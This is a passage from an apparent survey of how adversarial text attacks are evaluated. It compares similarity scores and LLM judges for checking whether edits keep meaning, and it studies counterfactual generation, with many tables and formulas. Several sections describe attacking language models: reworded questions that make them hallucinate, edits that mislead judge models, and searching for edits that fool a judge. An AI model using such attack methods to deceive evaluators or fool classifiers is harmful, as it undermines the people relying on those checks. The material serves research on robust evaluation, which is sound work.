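BERTScore outperformed USE on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. The probability of scoring a random paraphrase above a random non-paraphrase was 0.662 for BERTScore and 0.608 for USE. BERTScore also did better, by 0.710 to 0.635, on sentences that Morris had altered with synonyms and antonyms. But USE did better when an attack searched for edits that would pass, so good results on fixed pairs are not enough to show that a score will be reliable during an attack. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at detecting changes of one or two words and USE at detecting larger ones.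 Sultana and colleagues warn that replacing an adjective with its antonym could get an edit past a filter based on BERTScore.

At any given threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris concludes that most published adversarial examples may be real errors by the classifier. The experiment is too lenient to establish this. The antonym attack had to change at least three words, but a single swap such as "best" to "worst" is enough to reverse a review. Morris also assumed that the synonym edits kept the meaning and had no readers check them. In InCrediblAE, people did check, and they found that between 86% and 93% of the word-replacing teams' edits that fooled the classifier did not keep the meaning.

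### An encoder trained on labels

If the similarity model is at fault, a better one might solve the problem. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) trace the difficulty with antonyms to how USE and BERT learn. Both learn partly by predicting text from its context, and opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so the embeddings of such words end up close together.

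Herel and colleagues built an alternative called the Semantics-Preserving Encoder (SPE). It averages the sentence embeddings from seven small classifiers, each trained on labelled data such as reviews, emotions or sentence pairs. These embeddings should place words close together if they point to the same label and far apart if they point to different labels. USE gives "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 to "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 to "This movie is so tasty", while SPE gives the same pairs 0.63 and 0.95.

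Herel and colleagues ran TextFooler with each encoder on 1,000 texts per dataset. Five readers with native or near-native English then rated 100 successful edits for each combination of encoder and dataset, scoring similarity of meaning from 1 to 4. An edit passed if its average score was at least 2.5. The researchers multiplied the attack success rate by the share of edits that passed to get a joint success rate, which they called the "real" attack success rate.

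| Dataset | Attack success, USE | Joint success, USE | Attack success, SPE | Joint success, SPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% |
| Hateful tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 96.4% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Yelp | 90.5% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% |

SPE lowered the attack success rate slightly on every dataset but raised joint success. On Yelp, the share of successful edits that readers accepted rose from 8% to 42%. SPE also did better than BERTScore on all four datasets. For TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler, SPE instead raised the attack success rate, from at most 2.6% on any dataset with USE to between 8.2% and 12.6%, and readers accepted most of the successful edits made with SPE.

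A better encoder can therefore bring automatic scores closer to readers' judgments, but even with SPE, readers rejected 30% to 58% of TextFooler's successful edits. The test also suited SPE, because two of SPE's seven classifiers were trained on film and Yelp reviews, and all four test datasets are labeled for sentiment or offensiveness, where the label depends on tone. An encoder that places "good" far from "bad" may not distinguish 1986 from 1987, and Herel and colleagues didn't test SPE on factual claims.

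### How far fact checking is a special case

The InCrediblAE organisers call fact checking a clear outlier because every word matters. Their human ratings therefore show how badly similarity scores can fail rather than how they perform on average.

The evasion rates suggest that the ranking by joint success would look different for other tasks. An attack's joint success rate can't exceed its evasion rate, and SINAI changed only 10% of RoBERTa's predictions on rumours and 18% on COVID-19 tweets. OpenFact changed 71% and 99%, so it would match SINAI's highest possible joint success rates if 14% of its successful rumour edits and 18% of its successful COVID-19 edits preserved the meaning of the text. Those shares are only a little higher than its 11% in fact checking, so OpenFact probably did better than SINAI on both tasks.

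MMU_NLP would be harder for OpenFact to beat on the COVID-19 tweets. It changed 76% of the predictions there. If readers accepted 96% of those edits, as they did in the fact-checking task, OpenFact would need to preserve the meaning in about 74% of its own edits to match it. Only human ratings for the other tasks could show how the systems rank.

On the other three tasks, as on propaganda, the two linguists favoured the edits of TREPAT, the attack that uses a language model's rephrasings, over those of its strongest rival. Przybyła and colleagues report that when the linguists chose one edit over the other, they judged TREPAT's better at preserving meaning in 66% of the fact-checking cases, 69% of the rumour cases and 75% of the news cases. When both linguists judged the same pair and each made a choice, they agreed 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

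On news, BLEURT scores agreed with the linguists' preference. With BERT as the target, both versions of TREPAT averaged at least 0.90, while the strongest rival averaged 0.67. BLEURT can therefore agree with readers about a large difference between two attacks that both replace words or phrases. But the linguists only chose the better edit, so their choices don't show how often either attack kept the meaning.

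### Fact checking with newer attacks

Language models now rewrite whole claims, and similarity scores still miss changed facts. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B rewrite 400 false claims from FEVER, the dataset behind BODEGA's fact-checking task. One claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, but the correct year was 2007, according to the evidence. Mistral's rewrite changed the classifier's prediction, but it gave the correct year and added a rumour about 2005, so it no longer made the false claim.

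To detect such cases, a program breaks each claim into small statements, each with a subject, a relation, an object and details such as dates or quantities. A rewrite passes only if it still implies every statement in the original claim, though it may add new ones. Cen and colleagues compute a joint success rate, the share of correctly rejected claims whose rewrite passes and changes the prediction. For comparison, they also filter the successful rewrites by similarity alone, keeping those with a Sentence-BERT cosine similarity of at least 0.65.

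| Rewriting model and method | Target classifier | Attack success | After the similarity filter | Joint success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, leaving out details | Gemma-7B | 41.07% | 40.27% | 2.13% |
| Mistral-7B, leaving out details | Gemma-7B | 78.40% | 32.00% | 0.27% |
| GPT-4.1, complex rewriting | BERT | 57.10% | 55.29% | 51.66% |
| Mistral-7B, complex rewriting | BERT | 90.03% | 60.73% | 15.11% |

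The first row represents 154 successful rewrites out of 375 claims. The similarity filter removed three of them, but only eight of the 154 had kept the false claim. In the last two rows, Mistral leads GPT-4.1 on attack success, and narrowly after the filter, but GPT-4.1 leads by a wide margin on joint success.

The rewriting models had one attempt per claim and no feedback from the classifier, so a long search for edits that pass the similarity check can't explain these failures. However, Cen and colleagues deliberately set a lenient minimum score of 0.65. A stricter minimum would have removed more bad rewrites, and perhaps some good ones.

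The program that checks the statements was right on 87.5% of 400 pairs labelled by two experts, and it accepted 94% of the rewrites that the experts considered valid. But 19% of the rewrites it accepted had not preserved the claim. The sample included rewrites that didn't change the classifier's prediction. This 19% error rate could be higher among rewrites that did change it, because an accurate classifier changes its prediction mostly when the claim has changed.

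## Whether language models can judge if meaning was kept

Similarity scores miss changed facts, and readers can't rate every edit that an attack produces. A judge model might solve both problems, because it can compare the claims in two texts and is fast enough to rate every edit. Its ratings are only useful if they match those of readers, including on the edits that fooled the target classifier.

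### Five attacks rated by people and by GPT-4

Zhou and colleagues gave people and GPT-4 the same instructions for rating, from 1 to 5, how much meaning survived in the successful edits of five word-replacing attacks. The researchers then recalculated each attack's success rate without the edits that had changed the meaning. FGA is the faster version of GeneticAttack, and the BERTScores are multiplied by 100.

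| Attack | Average BERTScore | Attack success | Joint success, human raters | Joint success, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2T | 95.7 | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| PWWS | 94.7 | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| FGA | 95.3 | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |
| TextFooler | 96.0 | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| BAE | 95.1 | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |

BAE has a very high attack success rate, but the human raters rejected 88% of its successful edits. The average BERTScores do not reflect this. All five are within 1.3 points of each other, and TextFooler has the highest average but the second-lowest joint success rate.

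GPT-4 did much better. Its joint success rate was within 6.5 percentage points of the human rate for every attack, and it ranked the attacks in the same order except for PWWS and FGA, which were almost tied in the human ratings. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could distinguish poor synonym attacks from better ones.

However, the human raters were five of the paper's authors, and the instructions marked the changed words with brackets. Ordinary readers, who don't know what the researchers expect to find and have to spot the changes themselves, might agree less with GPT-4.

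### A small model trained on GPT-4's ratings

Rating every edit with GPT-4 is slow and costly, so Zhou and colleagues used it to train a cheaper judge. They ran TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack on 15,300 texts and had GPT-4 score the 13,797 successful edits and briefly explain each score. About 79% of these edits were to short excerpts from film reviews. They then trained TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, to produce the same scores and explanations.

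The new judge's score C(x′, x) gives a revised attack success rate:

ASR_ε = (number of successful edits with C(x′, x) ≥ ε) / (number of texts the classifier got right).

This is a joint success rate with a minimum score of ε. Applying the minimum after an attack has finished only removes bad edits. Zhou and colleagues also applied it during the search, so the search continued whenever an edit scored below the minimum. With BERT as the target and a minimum of 3, BAE's joint success rate on Yelp was 0.5% when they filtered afterwards and 68% when they filtered during the search. For TextFooler on AG News, the rates were 5.9% and 43.2%.

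Zhou and colleagues conclude that the score guides attacks towards valid edits, but the searches may also have found edits that the small model wrongly accepts. GPT-4's ratings provide a partial check, though not an independent one, because the small model learned from them. On MR film reviews, averaged over four attacks, 52.3% of the texts had a successful edit that the small model scored at least 3, but only 37.8% had one that GPT-4 accepted too. GPT-4 rejected more than a quarter of the edits that the small model had approved. The 37.8% is still much better than the 9.1% achieved, also by GPT-4's ratings, with a minimum BERTScore of 0.95.

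The published examples also give reason for caution. With the check in place, BAE changed "it really wasn't worth seeing" to "it almost wasn't needed seeing". In another, the small model gave a 3 to an edit that changed "far more witty than it is wise" to "not more funny than it is wise". This edit reverses the comparison but would pass a minimum score of 3.

### What 99% agreement means

Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4's scores agreed with the human scores 99% of the time, counting scores within one point of each other on the five-point scale as agreement. The scores were identical for 72% of the edits.

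A one-point difference is large here because most edits scored very low. The small model's average score was between 1.25 and 2.67 for every combination of attack, dataset and classifier in the main experiment. With BERT as the target, it gave a score of 3 or higher to at most about 5% of BAE's successful edits. A judge that gave every edit a 2 would therefore be within one point of the small model on at least about 95% of those edits.

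A one-point difference can also decide whether an edit counts. Raising the minimum score from 2 to 3 cut TextFooler's success rate on IMDB reviews by two thirds, so a judge that consistently scored edits one point too high could triple the measured success rate.

As further support, Zhou and colleagues applied a Mann–Whitney U test and found no significant difference between GPT-4's scores and the human ones. This test checks whether one set of scores tends to be higher than the other, but it doesn't compare the two scores for each text. If people gave 50 edits a 5 and another 50 a 1, and a judge did the reverse, the test would find no difference because both sets would contain the same scores. But the judge would be wrong by four points on every edit.

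The small model learned from GPT-4 but matched the human raters' scores more often, on 86% of the edits compared with GPT-4's 72%. The researchers ran GPT-4 at a setting that adds randomness to its answers, and training on thousands of examples may have averaged this randomness out. But a model that favoured the most common score would also match people more often. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, would help separate these explanations. A table showing how often the judge and the raters each accepted an edit at the chosen minimum score would be even more useful.

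### Reworded questions

A study from August 2026 reports agreement in this stricter way. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, tested language models that answer a question from a supplied document. The attacks could change the question but not the document. They measured success as

The attack success rate (ASR) is calculated over the questions whose answers were faithful before the edit. It is the fraction of those questions for which the answer was unfaithful after the edit and the original and edited questions are equivalent.

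An answer is faithful if the document supports it, and two questions are equivalent if each implies the other. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged both faithfulness and equivalence. For equivalence, its instructions also required the new question to have the same correct answer, add nothing irrelevant, and keep all key information.

The researchers tested five open and five commercial models on three datasets. Attacks that replaced single words or word pieces rarely succeeded, while attacks in which a language model rewrote the question succeeded far more often. Against the commercial models, the success rate of one such rewriting attack ranged from 10% to 70%. The highest rate was for GPT-5-mini on documents that deliberately contradict common knowledge, where the share of faithful answers fell from 72% to 22%.

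To validate the judge, two annotators applied its instructions to 150 randomly chosen examples. On equivalence, the judge's kappa was 0.680 with one annotator and 0.639 with the other, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.634. The judge therefore agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement between annotators is a more informative benchmark than perfect agreement because it shows how much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task.

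The success rates are approximate. One annotator rejected about 11% of the questions that the judge had accepted as equivalent, and the other about 19%. If the same shares applied to successful attacks, the 70% success rate would fall to between 57% and 63%. The shares among successful attacks could be higher, since the 150 examples were not limited to those attacks.

Some of the paper's examples show such errors. In one, an edit turned the question "What was the total number of shares of common stock" into one about the total number "per share". The target replied that it was unable to answer, which is reasonable because the question no longer makes sense. Another edit replaced a request for the best description of a disease with a request to classify an organism.

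Sharma and colleagues also show that a judge can catch many edits that a similarity threshold misses. In a small test of one word-level attack, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the questions' sentence embeddings. The judge still rejected 75% of the successful edits against one model and 80% against another. These shares are computed from the published success rates; the paper's "rejection rates" of 60% and 67% are shares of all questions. The rates are rough because they fit samples of only 12 to 15 questions, but they agree with the earlier evidence that a high similarity score is a weak guarantee that meaning was kept.

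The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, was also one of the targets, so it might have favoured its own answers. To check this, Sharma and colleagues compared its judgments with the annotators' on answers from Gemini and from GPT-5-nano. Kappa was 0.834 and 0.885 for Gemini's answers and 0.809 and 0.813 for GPT-5-nano's, so they found no sign of favouritism. But they checked only judgments of whether an answer was faithful, not whether the judge is more lenient towards questions reworded by a model from its own family.

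### Checking only the class

In their July 2026 paper on the attack LBA, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o assign a class to each edited text, then calculated the share of texts whose class matched the original label. This measures label preservation, which is easier for a model to judge than meaning preservation. Ten volunteers also labelled edited film reviews from the same five attacks on BERT.

| Attack | MR, GPT-4o | MR, readers | IMDB, GPT-4o | IMDB, readers |
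| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

GPT-4o's figures are within 4.2 points of the readers', and both ranked LBA first on both datasets. However, they judged different texts. The attacks had fewer classifier queries when producing the texts GPT-4o judged, and more queries generally lead to smaller edits. The similar averages are encouraging, but they can't show whether GPT-4o and the readers agreed on any particular review.

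Guo and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether it fully understood each text. On AG News, GPT-4o assigned the original topic to 87.4% of the articles edited by LBA but reported fully understanding only 15.5%. The second figure is hard to interpret because there is no equivalent for the unedited articles. Still, a news story can lose much of its content and remain recognisably about sport, so a judge that checks only the topic may approve texts that make little sense.

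### Recovering the question from the reply

Asking a judge model a single broad question may itself cause errors. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, tried a different approach to a related problem, which is to decide whether a model's reply provides what a request asked for. They call their measure the semantic reconstruction game, and it has four steps:

1. A language model sees only the reply and writes down the request that its content would answer. It ignores anything the reply merely repeats or refuses to provide. If nothing is left, the reply counts as not answering.
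2. A model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something slightly different.
3. A model compares the reconstructed request with each decoy in turn, in random order, and chooses the one that asks for the same thing as the original request, or neither.
4. The reply counts as an answer if the reconstruction wins most of the five comparisons.

The researchers compared the game with human labels on two sets of replies, using three small language models as judges. The error is the average difference between the measure's score and the human score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. On the first set, the error was between 0.136 and 0.154 for the game, depending on the judge, and between 0.165 and 0.191 when the same models answered yes or no. On the second set, it was between 0.170 and 0.286 for the game and between 0.296 and 0.439 for the yes-or-no answers. The game was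 more accurate with every judge, but its error varied more between judges on the second set.

Its errors go mostly in one direction. In a separate test on labelled types of reply, the average error was at most 0.012 for refusals but 0.425 for replies that did answer the request. Many of those replies didn't contain enough information to recover the question. Davis and colleagues describe the effect with two error rates. Let α be the share of answering replies from which the request can't be recovered, and β the share of non-answering replies from which it can. If r is the share of all replies from which the request can be recovered, the true share of answering replies, φ, satisfies

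(r − β)/(1 − β) ≤ φ ≤ r/(1 − α).

If α is 0.40 and β is 0.01, roughly the values measured for full answers and refusals, an r of 0.30 means that φ is between 0.29 and 0.50. The game therefore gives a conservative estimate, which may be much too low.

Nobody has shown that this works for edited texts, but it might. One model would restate the edited text's claim without seeing the original, and a second model would compare the restatement with near misses, such as a claim about the same film with a different release year. The comparison would focus on details that similarity scores often don't reflect.

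### When the judge shares the classifier's blind spots

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the target classifier can't reliably identify them. Suppose the classifier wrongly reads "It ranks among willams' top screen work" as negative. A judge with the same weakness would also call the review negative and conclude that the edit had changed its class. The researcher would then discard a real adversarial example, and the joint success rate would be too low. For counterfactuals that are supposed to change the true label, the rate would be too high, because the judge would confirm changes that readers don't see.

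Such shared mistakes are common among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so using a stronger judge may not help.

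Adding more judges is also a weak remedy, because five judges that agree may provide little more evidence than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different companies are about as correlated as judges from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

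Researchers should compare the judge's answers with human readers' on two groups of texts, those the target classifier got wrong and those it got right. If the judge makes many more mistakes in the first group, it tends to fail on the same texts as the classifier. Researchers have to repeat this comparison for each pair of judge and target, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also recommends. Choosing a judge from a different model family is sensible but not sufficient. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues report that even the best judge's rate of changed labels differed from the readers' by an average of 22.78 percentage points.

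### When the edit misleads the judge

An edit can also cause the judge to make mistakes even if nobody designed it to. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge. In another experiment, they attacked a GPT-4o model, and LBA changed its prediction for 71.7% of the MR reviews that it had classified correctly. If that model had judged whether those edited reviews kept their class, it would have output "no" every time, regardless of how readers classified them.

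The edits in the judging experiment were designed to fool BERT, so they may not fool GPT-4o as often. Still, GPT-4o gave only 66.2% of LBA's edited reviews their original label, compared with 91.5% accuracy on unedited reviews. The edits could have caused this drop by changing the sentiment or by misleading GPT-4o. Readers gave 70.4% of the edited reviews their original label, which suggests that most of the drop reflects real changes in sentiment or unclear text. To determine how much of the drop is due to GPT-4o's mistakes, we would need labels from both GPT-4o and readers for the same reviews.

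Those labels are useful only if the readers don't know what the judge decided. Researchers can also attack the judge by searching for edits that reverse the meaning but still get a high score, much as Morris did with similarity models. The share of texts for which the search succeeds shows how far an attacker could exploit the judge. It would also help to run the judge with and without the changed words marked, since a judge that needs the marks may overlook small changes in a long article.

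### When a search has selected the texts

Language model judges can agree closely with people on ordinary text. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two requests to a writing assistant would lead to the same edit. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 93 of 100 pairs (kappa 0.86). But nobody had searched for pairs that would fool the judge or another model.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows that results can be much worse on the output of attacks. It tested judges that decide whether an attack made a language model produce harmful content. People checked 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had accepted as successes and confirmed only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper mistakenly swaps this figure with the 78% that people did not confirm.) On a subset with equal numbers of real and false successes, four other judges were right only slightly more often than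 chance.

The judges would be more accurate on an attack's full output, which contains many obvious failures, than on this harder sample. But mistakes in the cases a judge accepts matter most, because those are the cases a success rate counts. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for wrongly accepted replies. Agreement among the judges didn't ensure accuracy either, since they were almost unanimous but wrong on some types of request.

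The check that fits this problem is to have readers label a random sample of each attack's own successful edits. A researcher can then correct the judge's figures for the whole set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) bases the correction on two quantities. In a test of meaning preservation, the sensitivity q₁ is the share of meaning-preserving edits that the judge accepts, and the specificity q₀ is the share of meaning-changing edits that it rejects. If θ is the true share of edits that keep the meaning, the judge will accept a share

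p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₁ + q₀ − 1).

Suppose a judge accepts 40% of an attack's successful edits, and that q₁ and q₀ were both 0.90 on ordinary sentence pairs. The corrected share is 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%. But if the judge rejects only 70% of the meaning-changing edits that this attack finds (q₀ = 0.70), the corrected share is 0.10/0.60, or about 17%. Using the ordinary pairs for the correction would then give an estimated joint success rate more than twice the real one.

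The formula cannot correct a judge that does no better than chance, because the denominator, q₁ + q₀ − 1, is then zero. When the denominator is close to zero, small errors in the labelled sample produce large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends publishing the denominator along with q₁, q₀ and a confidence interval. It also advises against using one correction for several models unless there is evidence that the judge is equally accurate on all of them. The same caution applies to using one correction for several attacks, because a judge may easily recognise BAE's antonyms but miss a changed date in a fluent paraphrase.

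## Whether the trade-off comes from the classifier or from the text generator

When success falls under a stricter meaning requirement, the cause may be the classifier or the generator (the program, language model or person that writes the edits). The classifier may handle most faithful rewordings correctly, leaving few that fool it, or there may be many that fool it but the generator doesn't find them. TextFooler's success rate on IMDB reviews fell from 85.0% to 13.9% when Morris and colleagues tightened its constraints, and they concluded that the classifier was fairly robust. But the rate would have been the same if a faithful rewording could fool the classifier on every review and the search had found one for only about one review in seven.

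The success rate is the product of two shares:

success rate = e × h,

where e is the share of texts for which a suitable edit exists, and h is the share of those texts for which the generator finds one. An attack measures only the product. Separating the two requires some independent way of finding out e, and the most direct way is to test every edit that the rules allow.

### Tables in which every input can be tested

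Mayne and colleagues did this for counterfactuals that a language model writes to explain its own predictions, so the same model is both classifier and generator. The inputs were small tables turned into sentences. In one dataset, the model had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 from their age and education. In another, it had to predict whether a house's price was above or below $1.5 million from its area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. In the third, it had to predict heart disease from a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

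Each dataset contained every combination of the chosen values, between 1,600 and 1,936 rows. The researchers collected a prediction from each of seven models for every row. They then asked each model to revise each row so that its answer would be the opposite, and looked up that model's prediction for the revised row.

With all the predictions known, the nearest row with the opposite prediction is known too. The measure of nearness is Gower's distance,

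d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ,

where p is the number of features and rangeₖ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of feature k. It runs from 0 for identical rows to 1 for rows at opposite extremes. If z* is the nearest row to z with the opposite prediction, the excess distance of a counterfactual z′ is

ED = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*).

This example uses the real feature ranges but invented predictions. A model prices the original house below $1.5 million, and the nearest house it prices above that is twice as large but otherwise the same.

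| Feature (range) | Original | Nearest valid counterfactual | Model's counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area in square feet (500–10,000) | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Bedrooms (1–5) | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Bathrooms (1–4) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Floors (1–4) | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The nearest valid counterfactual is at a distance of (2,000/9,500)/4, or 0.05. The model's is at (8,000/9,500 + 3/4 + 2/3 + 3/3)/4, or 0.81, so the excess distance is 0.76. The model's answer is valid, but the user can't learn from it that 4,000 square feet would have been enough. Such answers were common. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 returned the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time when it had to raise a price above the threshold.

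### Valid or minimal, but not both

The models wrote counterfactuals under two instructions. The first was only to make a revision that would change the answer. The second was to make the smallest such revision, and it included an explanation of how to calculate the distance. The table gives averages over the seven models, computed from the published results. Excess distance is calculated only for valid counterfactuals.

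| Dataset | Validity, any revision | Excess distance | Validity, smallest revision | Excess distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 97.1% | 0.13 | 36.3% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 0.36 | 19.6% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 0.02 |

Under the first instruction, o3 reached 100% validity on all three datasets but overshot by 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50. The 0.50 overshoot, on heart disease, is half the greatest possible distance between two patients. Under the second instruction, o3's validity fell to between 32% and 50%. On average, the models found a nearest counterfactual in only 2.9% of cases under the first instruction and 14.9% under the second.

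The tiny excess distances in the last column are less impressive than they look, because a small edit changes the prediction only when the original text was already close to the classifier's decision boundary. The average therefore covers mostly easy rows.

These results show that the failure came from the generator, because a closest valid counterfactual was available for the rows tested. A generator that always returned it would have had 100% validity and zero excess distance, so the classifier did not force a trade-off between them. Subtracting d(z, z*) also removes the part of the edit size that is due to the classifier, which an ordinary closeness score would count against the generator.

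Mayne and colleagues also examined why the models failed, and the models seemed not to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found no explicit attempt to do so. Instructions to make such predictions raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Unstable predictions weren't the main reason for failure, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 wordings of the income question. Poor arithmetic couldn't explain all the failures either, because the two DeepSeek reasoning models and o3 picked the nearest of four rows at least 98% of the time. The other four models did so 58% to 72% of the time.

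The models had one attempt per row and couldn't check their predictions before answering. A simple program that queried the model on every row would have found all the nearest counterfactuals. The experiment therefore shows that these models, from 2024 and 2025, were poor at explaining themselves in one attempt, but not that good counterfactuals are hard to find.

### Why the method doesn't carry over to free text

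Ordinary text has too many possible edits. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each has 10 possible replacements. Changing up to three words gives about 1.16 million texts, and changing any number gives about 7 × 10²⁰, not counting reordering or rephrasing.

The other obstacle is that distance is harder to define for text than for tables. For Llama 3.3 70B, the trade-off persisted under three other distance measures, including one based on sentence embeddings, but that check used tabular data. (The paper says it used house prices, but its figures for Gower's distance are identical to the model's income results.) In a table, any sensible measure puts a house of 4,000 square feet closer to the original than an otherwise identical one of 10,000. With text, edit distance puts "worst" closer to "best" than "top" is, so the nearest counterfactual depends on which score is used, and that choice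 is disputed.

One can still show that a particular counterfactual changed more than necessary. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* illustrates its method by changing "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which removes all three criticisms. Restoring one or two of them gives six smaller edits. If any of these also changes the prediction, the published edit was larger than necessary. If none does, a closer text with different wording may still exist, so the study doesn't claim that its counterfactuals are the smallest possible.

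The same study, from September 2026, seems to show that better generators avoid the trade-off. On film reviews, the smallest LLaMA model's edits changed its own prediction in 4.2% of cases and the largest model's did so in 89.3%, averaged over three ways of prompting. The largest model's edits also stayed closer to the originals. But each model classified its own edits, so the classifier changed along with the generator. The largest model may write better edits, or its predictions may be easier to change with a few sentiment words. Separating these explanations would require small and large models to write counterfactuals for the same classifier.

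*iFlip* does hold the classifier fixed, using the language model OLMo2-7B to write counterfactuals of news articles for BERT. One attempt with a simple prompt changed 30.8% of the predictions. Allowing up to five revisions and stopping at the first success changed 74.2%, even when the model received no feedback about what to fix. Many of the single-attempt failures therefore came from the generator. These flip rates alone are weak evidence about the trade-off, because a generator can change a topic prediction by writing a different article. The earlier result on film reviews is stronger evidence. One version of the method beat all its rivals there on both flip rate and similarity, so the classifier allowed a better trade-off than the rivals achieved.

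### Testing every typo

For adversarial text, researchers can make the set of edits small enough to test completely. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) did this with sentences from film reviews. Replacing up to three characters with their neighbours on the keyboard gave up to 1.4 million versions of a sentence, and replacing up to three words with synonyms gave up to 5,136.

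The researchers measured accuracy twice, first after an attack called HotFlip searched for a harmful edit, and then with a full check that counted a sentence as correct only if the classifier got every version right. The last column below, computed from their figures, gives h, the share of vulnerable sentences for which the search found a harmful edit.

| Edits | Training of the classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after the search | Accuracy after the full check | Vulnerable sentences found |
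| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typos | normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 62% |
| Typos | adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 8% |
| Typos | verifiable | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Synonyms | normal | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 90% |
| Synonyms | adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 79% |

In adversarial training, the classifier learns from the attack's edits as well as from ordinary text. After this training, typos found by the HotFlip search lowered accuracy by only four points, but those found by the full check lowered it by 53. The classifier had learned to resist HotFlip, so the search now missed 92% of the sentences in which a typo could still change the classifier's prediction.

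The generator's hit rate therefore depends on the classifier too, so comparing two classifiers under one attack can be misleading. The search found most of the vulnerable sentences when it used synonyms, because there were far fewer edits to try. A low success rate is better evidence of a robust classifier when the set of edits is small.

The full check covers every edit that the rules allow, but nobody asked readers whether those edits kept the meaning. One edit turned "choose your reaction" into "choose tour reaction", which a reader would probably correct. Another turned "fails loudly" into "fails aloud", which less clearly keeps the meaning. So the vulnerable share is an upper limit on the share of sentences vulnerable to a meaning-preserving edit from the same set.

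To avoid testing edits one by one, Huang and colleagues also calculated bounds on the score that each class could receive after any allowed edit. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed edit can change the prediction. If the bounds overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the bounds may be too wide. The "verifiable" classifier in the table was trained to keep its bounds narrow, which lowered its ordinary accuracy by almost six points. The researchers tried this only on shallow networks and expected the bounds to widen as layers are added.

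### One classifier, several generators

Where full checks are impossible, a study can still keep the classifier fixed and change the generator. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) compares word-replacing attacks on classifiers of film reviews. It tests GeneticAttack, which limits replacements by embedding distance and fit with the context, under its usual limits and under looser ones. The paper's own attack takes replacements from HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by basic units of meaning, and uses a different search method.

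Readers then labelled the sentiment of 200 edited reviews for each attack. The last column is the product of the two published rates, an estimate of the share of all attempts that both changed the prediction and kept the label.

| Classifier | Generator | Attack success | Label kept | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiLSTM | GeneticAttack, usual limits | 67.7% | 65.5% | 44% |
| BiLSTM | GeneticAttack, looser limits | 90.3% | 59.5% | 54% |
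| BiLSTM | HowNet attack | 93.8% | 70.5% | 66% |
| BERT | GeneticAttack, usual limits | 66.2% | 74.5% | 49% |
| BERT | GeneticAttack, looser limits | 83.5% | 56.5% | 47% |
| BERT | HowNet attack | 91.2% | 72.0% | 66% |

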